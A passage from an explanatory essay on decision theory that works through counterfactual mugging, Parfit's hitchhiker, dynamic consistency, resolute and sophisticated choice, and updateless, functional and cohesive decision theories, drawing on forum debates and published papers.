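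The site was open too briefly to show whether honour ratings make people pay. The third party already held the loser's money, so it could have made the ratings unnecessary simply by removing the button.

A reputation is worth less when everyone knows which bet will be the last. Suppose the betting runs for exactly ten weeks, with no discounting, and other people look only at your record. Then it is worth paying after any loss up to and including the seventh week. After a loss in the seventh week, three bets remain, and they are worth $105 to you if you will default on your next loss, which is more than the $100 you owe. After a loss in the eighth week, the remaining two are worth only $90, so you do better to keep the $100.

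If your partners can also work out what you will do, they won't bet with you in the tenth week, because you won't pay when there is no later bet to protect. That makes the ninth week the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier week, back to the first. You miss out on ten bets worth $100 in total, although you have never defaulted on anything. A participant in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging* makes the same point about a repeated version of Omega's game, arguing that the universe will end some day and that non-payment in the last rounds will spread back to the first. An opponent answers that he couldn't predict the odds of another round well enough for this to happen to him. If the chance of another week stays constant, there is indeed no known last round from which to reason backwards.

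Repetition alone doesn't give every updateful agent a reason to pay, either. Suppose your partners ignore the record and make a fresh forecast each week. One commenter points out that paying today then doesn't cause tomorrow's offer. Another replies that the reasoning that leads you to refuse Omega today will probably lead you to refuse tomorrow too. Paying is therefore a sign that you will gain about $4,950 from each future round, rather than about nothing. An EDT agent can count that as a reason to pay, though the first commenter calls this self-deception. A CDT agent cannot, because paying doesn't cause the later forecasts.

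### Paying when only a forecast matters

The argument is harder to assess when there are no later dealings. One example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in a desert, and a driver stops. She will take you to town only if she expects you to give her $100 when you get there. You have no cash and no way to sign an enforceable contract, and you will never see her again. She is very good at telling from people's faces whether they will pay. Paying gains you nothing once you are in town, so if you are an updateful agent who cares only about yourself, you would keep the money. The driver can see that, so she leaves you in the desert.

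In the hitchhiker case, people who would pay get to town and are $100 poorer. That is much better than dying, and the person who pays is the one who benefits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes the hitchhiker from counterfactual mugging on this ground. An agent who pays after losing a bet got only a chance of winning for her money, and that chance is gone. Her situation is closer to counterfactual mugging, Nesov's case with a $100 payment and a $10,000 prize. The main difference is that you agreed to the stranger's bet, whereas nobody consulted you about Omega's.

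A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* compares Omega's request to a more ordinary case. Two tickets remain in a lottery, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But others in the discussion point out that you will go on living next to him, and that he might have given you the prize even if he had expected you not to repay him. A feeling that you owe Bob $100 is therefore weak evidence about what you should do when the only link between paying and the prize is a forecast.

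The forecast also has to be accurate. Suppose the stranger with the $120 bet judges people correctly with probability r. Someone who pays is offered the bet with probability r, and it is worth $10 to her on average. Someone who doesn't pay is offered it by mistake with probability 1 − r, and it is worth $60 to her, since she collects on heads and pays nothing on tails. Being a payer is better only if 10r is greater than 60(1 − r), so r must be above 6/7, or about 86 percent. If the stranger is right only four times in five, the non-payer does better, with an expected $12 against $8. In Omega's game, r only has to be above 50.5 percent, because the prize is so large compared with the payment. For ordinary bets at nearly fair odds, then, a forecast that isn't based on a track record gives a weak incentive to be honest unless the forecaster is remarkably perceptive.

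The argument also depends on who else is making forecasts. One commenter imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, then with Nesov's stakes, refusers expect to make more money than payers when p is above about one third. Others reply that once you know you are dealing with Omega, No-mega is too unlikely to matter. The problem is minor in ordinary betting because few people reward others for not paying their debts.

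If the forecast is good and nobody rewards refusal, then before the toss you want to be a person who pays. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* concludes that you should pay if you lose, because wanting to be someone who does X in situation Y commits you to doing X when Y occurs. Another, who works on AI systems that can modify themselves, argues that any system that refuses to pay will rewrite itself to pay, and that a decision theory that recommends its own replacement isn't worth much study.

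*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 forum post, presents this as a choice about a successor. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega's request, and the AI will receive the resulting money. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays if asked, which is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet. The bet is favourable, so the AI should accept it.

The AI, however, makes its choice before it knows the result. A critic in the earlier discussion asks which information you should judge by, and thinks the natural answer is the information you have when Omega asks. Another does the sum for someone who has never thought about the matter until Omega appears. If paying now settles how she will respond in future, and p is the chance that she will meet such an offer again, then paying is worth 4,950p − 100. She should pay only if p is above about 2 percent. But that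 reason lies in the future, like the reason for keeping a good record, and Nesov rules it out by having Omega leave for good. (Whether the later self is bound by the earlier one at all is a dispute of its own.)

Some people have looked for a reason to pay that an updateful agent could accept even after losing. Perhaps Omega makes its forecasts by simulating you, so you can't be sure that you are the original. If you are the simulation and you pay, the original gets $10,000. If Omega runs the simulation only on heads, and you care about what the original receives, a 1 percent chance that you are the simulation is enough to justify paying. But this reason depends on how Omega makes its forecasts. As someone replied in the same discussion, Omega may only need to check which decision theory you follow. A perceptive stranger at a bar presumably isn't simulating you either.

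### Ahead on both sides of the coin

So far the payer has done better than the refuser only on average, and she is $100 worse off if the coin lands tails. A participant in the forum debates proposed removing this disadvantage by letting the agent bet on Omega's coin beforehand.

Before the toss, the payer bets $5,050 on tails at even odds with a third party. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 and she loses $5,050 on the side bet. If it lands tails, she wins $5,050 and gives Omega $100. She gains $4,950 either way, while a refuser who makes no side bet gains nothing.

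The refuser can bet on the coin too. If she puts X dollars on heads, she finishes with X on heads and −X on tails. The payer can then bet X − 5,050 on heads, where a negative amount means a bet on tails, and finish with 4,950 + X on heads and 4,950 − X on tails. This again puts the payer $4,950 ahead on both sides. No refuser can finish ahead of a payer on both sides. An even-odds bet adds as much to the result on one side as it takes from the result on the other, so the payer's two results always add up to $9,900 and the refuser's always add up to zero. Refusing is therefore a dominated policy, one that does worse than some other available policy in every state of the world. The refuser misses a sure gain, though she still suffers no sure loss.

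An obvious objection is that the agent in Nesov's case knows nothing about Omega until after the toss, so she has no reason to bet $5,050 on tails. If she knew in advance, she could sign a contract like Nesov's, or leave $100 with someone who would give it to Omega if the coin landed tails. An updateful agent would willingly do either, and could then make the same side bet and guarantee herself the same $4,950.

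Without a contract or a deposit, the side bet doesn't help her. Once she has won $5,050 on tails, she would still rather keep the $100 Omega asks for. Omega foresees this, so on heads it gives her nothing and she loses $5,050 on the side bet. The side bet turns an expected gain into a certain one for an agent who was going to pay anyway, but it gives someone who has seen the coin land tails no new reason to pay.

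Forum contributors Chris Leong and cousin_it independently devised the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which needs neither advance knowledge nor a side bet. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
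| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Always paying dominates never paying. Yet whichever way the coin lands, an agent who judges only by what her payment will cause sees a $100 cost and no benefit, because the $10,000 depends on what she would have done had it landed the other way. So she keeps her $100 either way and never gets the $10,000. Signing a contract before the toss would solve the problem, but Omega tells her about the game too late.

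This is a better argument than the side bet, though it doesn't count against every updateful agent. Someone who follows EDT may reason that if she pays on heads, she would very probably have paid on tails too. Paying is then a sign that $10,000 is coming, so she pays even though she has updated on the coin. But she would have seen something different on tails, so her two choices needn't match. How closely they match depends on the agent, and EDT gets her the $9,900 only if she thinks they match closely enough.

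The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma also doesn't settle whether an agent should pay after losing a bet. A consistent payer in that case receives $10,000 in the world she is in, but after losing to the stranger, or to Omega in the original game, she receives nothing. An agent can consistently pay in the first case and refuse after a lost bet, as defenders of the example accept. They conclude only that she shouldn't adopt a general rule of ignoring every possibility her evidence has excluded. If she treats her choices after heads and after tails as unconnected, that rule costs her $9,900 however the coin lands.

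### A bet that happens only once

Another reply questions whether an isolated case can tell us anything. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* says that expected utility implicitly assumes many trials, so it is bound to have trouble with unique events. This goes too far, since the art dealer has only one painting and can still put a price on a bet about it.

On a more careful version of the reply, an agent has to learn how to make decisions, just as she has to learn facts. If she has never met anything like Omega's offer, she has had nothing to learn from, so no response to it is more reasonable than another. She may refuse the first few such offers without being irrational. But it would be unreasonable to go on refusing forever when she could see that people who pay do better over a long run of tosses.

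Those who make this reply also doubt that the isolated case is as isolated as it sounds. Nesov's agent is certain that Omega is honest, that its forecasts are reliable, and that the coin was fair. She must have got these beliefs somewhere, perhaps from other people's dealings with Omega. In that case she has already had a chance to consider how she would respond and to notice what happens to people who refuse.

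Their opponents answer that she could learn all the facts from a trustworthy witness and still face the decision only once. They also think the appeal to long-run results begs the question. Payers do better on average because the average includes the tosses that landed heads, and the dispute is over whether those tosses should matter to someone who has seen tails. Defenders of paying can reply that leaving heads out of the average also begs the question, since it assumes the updateful view. An agent with a complete record of Omega's dealings would find both that payers came out far ahead overall and that everyone who paid after tails was $100 poorer for it.

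## When later choices agree with the earlier plan

Someone who pays after losing a bet and someone who refuses could agree before the toss that paying is the better policy. They disagree only once the coin has landed tails. In most decisions, the later choice agrees with the earlier plan. The traveller planned to buy a bet on a late train only if it had snowed, and when she saw snow in the morning, buying was still her best choice.

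An agent is dynamically consistent in a decision problem if the policy she judges best at the start is still the one she judges best at every later point it leads to. *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a review by Lotito, adds that a change of plan makes her inconsistent only if new information didn't cause it. The traveller's policy already covers snow, so snow doesn't excuse departing from it, but a rail strike she never thought of would.

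Economists often use a stricter condition that covers the agent's whole ranking of policies. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) uses a version in which an agent prefers policy f to policy g after learning E exactly when she prefers "f if E, otherwise g" to g beforehand. So the traveller prefers buying to declining on a snowy morning exactly when, the night before, she prefers "buy if it snows, otherwise decline" to "always decline". *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) calls agreement about the best policy "time consistency". It uses "dynamic consistency" to mean that if an agent will prefer f to g whatever she learns, she already prefers f to g. It shows that neither condition implies the other. The dispute about paying is over the best policy, so consistency here means agreement about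 the best policy.

### Why updating and planning usually agree

Suppose the agent will make one observation and then act. Write P(s) for her prior credence in state s, and u(s, a) for her payoff if the state is s and she does a. If her payoff depends only on the state and on what she does after the observation she actually makes, the value of a policy is

V = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(s, the act her policy assigns to what she observes in s).

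Each state belongs to one observation, so she can group the states by observation:

V = sum over all observations E of P(E) × (expected payoff, given E, of the act her policy assigns to E).

The sum has one term for each observation, and her act after E appears only in the term for E. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. Multiplying by P(E) doesn't change which act has the highest expected payoff given E. An updateful agent picks that act when she observes E, so her separate choices together form the best policy.

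The value of the traveller's policy splits in this way into one term for a snowy morning and one for a dry morning, so she makes the same choices whether she decides at night or in the morning.

The derivation also shows where the art dealer goes wrong. She plans not to conditionalize on the laboratory's report, so she will rank her acts by different weights from those in the sum. As a result, she will sell a bet that she would not sell under the policy that is best by her present credences.

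### What breaks the sum

When a predictor makes the payoff after one observation depend on the act after another, the expected payoff no longer splits into terms that each depend on a single act. In the stranger's bet, as in counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying on tails raises the payoff after heads and lowers the payoff after tails, but an updateful agent who has seen tails counts only the payoff after tails.

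Forgetting can also make later choices disagree with the earlier plan. Suppose a driver approaches two exits that look alike and can't remember whether she has already passed one. She gets nothing if she turns off at the first exit, $4 if she turns off at the second, and $1 if she drives past both. If she can't randomize, her best policy is to drive on, because a policy of turning off would take her off at the first exit. But when she reaches an exit, she thinks it equally likely to be either one. If she considers only this exit, turning off looks worth $2, more than the $1 she gets by driving on. Her policy makes the same choice at both exits, so her payoff isn't a sum of separate terms for each exit. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, mentions this puzzle of the absentminded driver as a case where an agent's beliefs change too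 oddly for us to expect planning and acting to agree.

The derivation also assumes that the agent values a gamble by its expected payoff. Anyone who maximizes expected utility obeys the independence axiom. If she prefers lottery A to lottery B, she also prefers a gamble that includes some chance of A to the same gamble with B in its place. Many people violate this axiom. Lotito describes the standard example, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

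The two options in each pair differ only if an event with an 11 percent chance occurs. One option then gives $1 million for certain, and the other gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. In 1968 Howard Raiffa turned this into a two-stage problem, in which you first learn whether the event has occurred and choose only if it has. You then face the same choice in both pairs, so if you choose the same way each time, you depart from one of your two plans.

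Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends preferences like these. Her imaginary agent Rhoda gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Rhoda starts from the worst payoff, and for each step up to a better one, she adds the size of the step times the square of the probability of doing at least that well. (Someone who maximized expected value would use the probability itself.) Suppose that Rhoda will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets and has to choose between two prizes:

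| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Risky | $0 | $200 | $100 |

Before the draw, the risky prize is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = $99.01 to her, so she prefers the safe one. If she then learns that her number is below 12, the risky prize offers 10 chances in 11 of $200, which she values at about $165, so she prefers that. If her number is 12 or higher, the prizes are the same. She therefore knows in advance that the news can only change her preference from safe to risky. The value she gives a plan is not a sum of separate parts for each thing she might learn, because the weight she gives each payoff depends on how it ranks among all the others, including those on tickets that the news has excluded.

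An agent with no single prior can face a similar conflict. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, adapted here to weather, an agent knows that the probability of rain tomorrow is two thirds. She will see whether a neighbour's light is on, but does not know how the light is related to rain. She therefore considers every prior that gives rain a probability of two thirds, and chooses whatever has the best expected result under the least favourable of them. If a wrong forecast costs her $1, the best policy is to predict rain whether the light is on or off, with an expected loss of 33 cents.

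Once she sees the light on, however, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the prior. Predicting either rain or a dry day could then have an expected loss of the full dollar. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 50 cents, so she tosses one, and she does the same if the light is off. But the overall probability of rain is two thirds, so rain can't be impossible both when the light is on and when it is off. She guards against a different worst case after each observation, and no prior in her set includes both.

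Grünwald and Halpern don't regard this as a real inconsistency. They compare the problem to two games against a bookmaker, who picks the least favourable prior either before or after the agent sees the light. Each game has its own best strategy, and the agent can stick to that strategy throughout. Planning and updating also agree if her set of priors is rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of its probabilities for the observations with its probabilities given each observation. Bastianello and colleagues treat each prior as an expert's opinion and propose adding experts until the set is rectangular. In the rain example, though, this would admit every possible prior, so the agent would have to give up the one thing she knew, that the probability of rain is two thirds.

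### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

When an agent makes several choices in a row, the plan CDT recommends can differ from the acts it recommends at each step, even if she learns nothing about the world in between. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* compares four principles that someone might mean by dynamic consistency. Schwarz calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally pick it from a list of all the plans, and implementable if she could rationally choose each of its acts when the time comes.

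When a predictor is involved, the act that CDT favours can depend on what the agent expects to do. An option is an equilibrium if it has the highest causal expected utility given that she chooses it. Permissive CDT allows any equilibrium, while best-equilibrium CDT allows only the one with the highest expected payoff.

| Principle | What it requires | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | Every choosable plan is implementable | Under permissive CDT, apart from some odd cases; not under best-equilibrium CDT |
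| DC2 | If a plan maximizes expected utility, so does each of its acts after the earlier ones | Not under CDT |
| DC3 | If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable partway through | Under permissive CDT; not under best-equilibrium CDT |
| DC4 | As DC2, but she evaluates the plan and its acts on the supposition that she follows the plan | Under CDT, given certain assumptions about what she would do later |

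Schwarz tests DC1 with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box. You may take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide, and the predictor can foresee that you will toss the coin but not how it will land. Before opening the box, you bet on whether the predictor correctly forecast how many boxes you took. Betting that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

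If you have to choose a whole plan, the only equilibrium is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average. If you settled on taking one box and betting on the predictor, you would expect to find $100 in the box and win $125 in total. But given that expectation, you would get $175 by taking both boxes and betting against the predictor, so the plan isn't an equilibrium. The other plans fail in similar ways.

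If you make the choices one at a time, you can't switch both acts at once. You know that you will bet on the predictor later, so under best-equilibrium CDT you take one box now and end up with $125. You do better when you can't choose a whole plan, because an agent who can will toss the coin, and the box is then as likely to be empty as full.

DC2 fails because a plan can look best while you expect not to follow it, but not once you expect to. Someone who expects to take one box assigns a value of $175 to taking both and betting against the predictor. If she takes both, she expects the box to be empty and the bet to lose, which would leave her $25 down.

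DC3 is the most popular version in the literature, and Schwarz has a counterexample to it as well. You choose whether to press each of two buttons, one after the other. If the predictor forecast that you would press only the first, you get $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. After any other forecast, you get $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, pressing both is the only equilibrium. Pressing only the first isn't one, because if the predictor had forecast it, you could get $15 by pressing neither. Once you have pressed the first button, you can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes an equilibrium. It is worth $12, compared with $10 for pressing both, so according to best-equilibrium CDT you should stop.

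Schwarz doubts that DC3 deserves its popularity. He sees no reason why an agent's opinion of a plan should stay stable as she carries it out if carrying it out would be irrational. His earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, explains why these conflicts between plans and later choices can be rational under CDT. An agent directly controls only her present act and should treat her later acts like those of another person. If she chose among whole plans, she would be assuming control that she doesn't have.

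### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1956, Robert Strotz raised the problem of foreseen conflict for consumers whose tastes change over time. Lotito illustrates the possible responses with a later example by Peter Hammond. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, and he would rather never start than become an addict. But if he starts, he will become addicted and no longer want to stop.

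A naive chooser picks whatever plan looks best at each moment, without considering what he will want later. He starts the drug intending to stop, changes his mind and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and rules out any plan he won't carry out. He sees that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts. A resolute chooser, whom McClennen described in 1990, adopts the plan he likes best and keeps to it even when he later prefers something else. He takes the drug and then stops.

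The sophisticated chooser avoids addiction but misses the outcome he wanted most. The resolute chooser gets that outcome if he can act against what he wants at the time. An addict may be unable to do this, but it is more plausible for someone who has lost $100 to a stranger.

Sophisticated choice is often treated as a game among the agent's successive selves. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows that sophisticated choice can be characterized without multiple selves, using assumptions about how a single person ranks whole decision problems.

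According to Buchak, the choice between the two methods depends on what an agent is. Sophisticated choice suits an agent who is a series of selves who each decide alone, because she can influence her later self only as she might influence another person, with rewards, penalties or fewer options. Resolute choice makes more sense if the agent is the whole person over time, because it is then odd for her to treat her own future acts as fixed while she deliberates. David Gauthier would combine the methods, using resolute choice only where sophisticated choice would leave the agent worse off.

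Resolute choice resembles updateless choice, but a resolute agent carries out a plan she adopted earlier, whereas an updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under her prior, even if she never considered that policy before. In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns of the game only after the coin toss, so a resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out.

### Risks already borne

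Rhoda's conflict depends on two assumptions, which Bradley and Stefánsson set out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Reduction requires her to value a plan as she would value the single gamble it amounts to. Consequentialism requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen. An agent who rejects consequentialism can keep Rhoda's preferences and still carry out the plan, but she has to explain why outcomes that can no longer happen should affect her choice.

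In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) answers that a risk the agent has already borne, like a meal she has already eaten, can still affect what she should want next. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers tossing to handing the treat over, and asks her to toss again. If only what can still happen matters, he has a point, and he could make it again after every toss he loses. His mother refuses because he has already had his chance.

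The mother seems right. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that another toss would be unfair, because a child who gets a second toss after losing the first has an overall chance of three quarters. They also consider a harder case, in which the mother can either give a third child the whole treat or toss a coin between the other two and give the winner all but a crumb. After the toss, giving the whole treat to the third child would do slightly more good. They argue that the mother should still give the treat to the winner, because otherwise she would take back the fair chance she had given the other two.

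The usual objection is that the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. A treat that a child wins in a fair toss differs from one that the mother hands over as a favour. If the description includes this difference, the mother can maximize expected utility both before and after the toss, and the example can no longer be used to defend people who violate independence. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the case can be described either way and think the mother's conduct is reasonable on both descriptions. But nobody has a claim to fairness in Rhoda's draw. Once Rhoda knows that her number is below 12, it is hard to see what she still has from the tickets she didn't draw. Bradley and Stefánsson also don't extend their defence of resolute choice to people who dislike unknown probabilities. Such people would gain nothing lasting by keeping to the plan, and they would have to ignore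 a change in their information.

Border and Segal (1994) raise a technical objection in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*. If an agent is consistent in Machina's sense and her preferences vary smoothly, then after an event that was improbable enough beforehand, her preferences must be arbitrarily close to those of someone who maximizes expected utility. She therefore has little room to be like Rhoda after such an event.

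Someone who has lost to the stranger could borrow Machina's reply and say that she had a real chance at $120 and now owes payment for it. That gives her a reason to pay if she values having had the chance, but an agent who cares only about money doesn't value it, because it brought her no money.

### Inconsistency, sure loss and the price of binding

Whether a dynamically inconsistent agent suffers a sure loss depends on how she chooses. Suppose Rhoda holds the risky prize. Before the draw, a bookmaker offers to swap it for the safe one if she pays him 50 cents. If her number is below 12, he then offers to swap it back for another 50 cents. A naive Rhoda accepts each offer. If her number is below 12, she ends up $1 worse off than if she had kept the risky prize. Otherwise, she ends up 50 cents worse off. She loses either way, so the bookmaker has made a diachronic Dutch book against her.

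A sophisticated Rhoda foresees the second exchange and declines the first. She keeps the risky prize and loses nothing, although her preferences are as inconsistent as before. Foresight didn't always save the art dealer, because Skyrms's bookmaker could still make her a bad offer after she declined his first one. Rhoda's bookmaker has nothing to offer her if she already holds the risky prize.

Foresight can still cost her money. Suppose she has to choose a prize after learning whether her number is below 12. Left to herself, she will choose the risky prize if it is below 12, and she now values that prospect at $99.01. A friend offers to hold her to the safe prize for a fee f, and she will agree to any f below 99 cents. If f is 50 cents, she ends up with $99.50 whatever her number is, while a resolute agent with the same preferences takes the safe prize without paying and gets $100. The sophisticated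 agent is therefore worse off than the resolute agent by f in every state.

The same thing can happen to an updateful agent who values every dollar equally. She won't pay the stranger after tails, so the stranger won't bet with her. But she could pay a lawyer a fee f to hold $100 of her money and give it to the stranger if she loses, then show the stranger the contract. Any f below $10 is worth paying. She then ends up with 120 − f dollars on heads and −100 − f on tails, f less in each case than someone who would have paid without a contract.

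Neither agent has been Dutch booked. Rhoda still finishes with $99.50, and the updateful agent still wins money on heads. Each pays for a service that improves her prospects by her own standards. Each is worse off in every state only compared with someone who would have kept to the plan without help.

Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether she could have done the same. Buchak discusses a case by Rachael Briggs in which someone offers Rhoda advance news about her ticket along with a small bonus. If the bonus is 50 cents, a sophisticated Rhoda declines the offer, because the news would lead her to choose the risky prize. She takes the safe $100, although accepting the offer and then choosing the safe prize would have given her $100.50 whichever ticket she held. Briggs says this plan was available because Rhoda could have performed each act in it. Buchak replies that Rhoda could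 not have chosen the whole plan at any one time, and that anyone who finds this excuse inadequate has no reason to favour sophisticated choice.

The binding-fee argument also assumes that being able to bind yourself doesn't change what other people have already done. In Schwarz's coin problem, an agent who can choose a whole plan expects $75, and one who makes her choices separately expects $125. An agent in that problem should refuse to bind herself, even for free.

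## How updateless theories choose and why they avoid sure losses

An agent who wants to bind herself to a policy needs someone to hold her to it, such as a lawyer or a friend, and she must learn of the bet early enough to arrange this. An updateless agent needs neither outside help nor advance notice, because she can work out the best policy after the coin has landed and follow it then.

Wei Dai published the first theory of this kind on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. People later called it updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai corrected it the following year, and in the corrected form the agent goes through five steps:

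1. She takes her prior and leaves it as it is, whatever she has observed since.
2. She lists the policies open to her. With two possible acts and ten possible observations, there are 1,024 of them.
3. She computes the value of each policy by the prior: V(policy) = sum over all states s of P(s) × (her payoff in s if that is her policy).
4. She picks the policy with the highest value.
5. She looks up the act that this policy assigns to the observation she has made, and performs it.

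Her payoff in a state may now depend on her whole policy, not only on what she does after her observation there. Someone who has lost the stranger's coin toss looks up "tails" in her policy and pays, because paying is the better policy. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, both sides of the coin keep the same weight even after the agent learns which one came up.

Her evidence still matters, but only at step 5. An updateless traveller still looks out of the window before she bets on the train.

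### A program that never updates

Dai's original post describes the agent as a computer program that takes all its memories and perceptions as input and has to choose an output. Dai asks what would follow from each possible output. Any other part of the world that runs the same program on the same input would give the same output. So would a different program that always gives the same outputs as the agent, and a good predictor's model of the agent may be such a program. The agent considers every place where the course of the world depends on its output, and picks the output that leads to the whole course of events it most prefers. If it doesn't know which of several worlds it is in, it can weight them by their probabilities.

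Dai's program never conditionalizes. If the program never receives this input in a possible world, and that world doesn't otherwise depend on its answer, the world contributes the same amount whatever the program does, so the program can ignore it. The world where the stranger's coin lands heads does depend on the answer, so it stays in the calculation.

Dai tests the idea on an ordinary forecasting problem. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and the program must state the probability of red before each draw. Its score for a draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The program gets the best average score by stating the proportion of red among the remaining balls. It starts at 1/2, then moves to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A conditionalizer would give the same probabilities.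 They agree because each answer affects only the score for the next ball, which lets the average total score be split into separate terms, one for each sequence of draws.

### One act or a whole policy

In the 2009 version, the agent didn't compare policies. She chose an act for the observation she had made, and left her acts after other observations to take care of themselves. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In the first, an agent who has received input X computes for every possible output Y

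value of Y = sum over all histories h of M(X, Y, h) × U(h).

Here h is a complete history of the world and U(h) is its utility. M(X, Y, h) is the probability she gives to h on the supposition that she answers X with Y. In the corrected version, she computes for every policy f

value of f = sum over all histories h of M(f, h) × U(h).

The second formula contains no input. As McAllister points out, the agent can therefore do the calculation once, remember the best policy and never compute an expected value again.

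Dai made the change because of a puzzle about two copies. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under the first version, you ask what follows if you choose A. Copy 2 might also choose A. By symmetry, it would then choose B if you chose B, so you get nothing either way. Or copy 2 might make the opposite choice, in which case A and B are both worth $10 and you may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither of you gets anything.

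Under the corrected version, you compare four policies. Two give both numbers the same letter and are worth nothing. The other two, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", are each worth $10. You and your copy go through the same list in the same order, so you both settle on "A for 1 and B for 2". You then look up your own numbers, and you choose A while your copy chooses B.

Defenders of the first version replied that it could succeed if the agent started with suitable beliefs. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will choose A, both collect $10. They are right, but nothing in the first version leads an agent to such beliefs.

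The trouble can arise even when a single policy is best and there is no tie to break. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), the forum contributor cousin_it describes such a game. Alice and Bob, who reason alike, sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may or may not match. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

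"Press the button you are told to press" is the best policy. But suppose Alice uses the first version and relies only on what she can prove. She can consider what happens if everyone told to press button 1 obeys, but she can't prove anything from this about what Bob will do, because he may have been told to press button 2. Someone in the same discussion objects that Alice would still obey unless she thought her obedience made Bob's less likely. The first version's performance therefore depends on what an agent believes she would do given other observations.

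### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from much the same idea as Dai, that an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function and other things in the world may depend on that function too. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good forecast matches the agent's decision because the predictor has an accurate model of her reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells her to choose the output that would have the best results, given that the forecast changes with it.

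An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent does. The theories differ on correlations that have nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In one example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT in its usual form recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of having the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on what the agent decides.

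Dai preferred something closer to EDT. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, said that Dai was holding out for a theory in which the agent conditions on her choice, using probabilities that also cover logical facts she is unsure of. Neither side has a finished account. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what would follow if the function gave an output other than the one it gives by logical necessity.

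FDT's advice is updateless. In a variant of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put $1 million in the second box only if she forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When the agent sees that both are full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both because, as Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, the agent is then certain to get an extra $1,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because the agent would have committed herself to this in advance. An FDT agent has no use for a blindfold, but an EDT agent would even pay for one, because she knows she would take both boxes if she saw the money.

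The formulas in the 2017 paper rank single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to rank whole policies, but that the choice makes no difference to the problems they discuss. cousin_it complains that the published theory went back to Dai's first version, which is a fair objection for an agent who wants to avoid sure losses.

### Cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham reached a similar theory through a dispute about commitment. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had suggested that a decision theory isn't at fault if it serves people badly only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham replied that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. How well she would do in that problem doesn't excuse the advice she gets when she can't bind herself, especially if another theory gives better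 advice in that case.

His example of such a theory is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. She ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, by

CoEU(strategy) = sum over all worlds w of ic(w : strategy) × iu(w).

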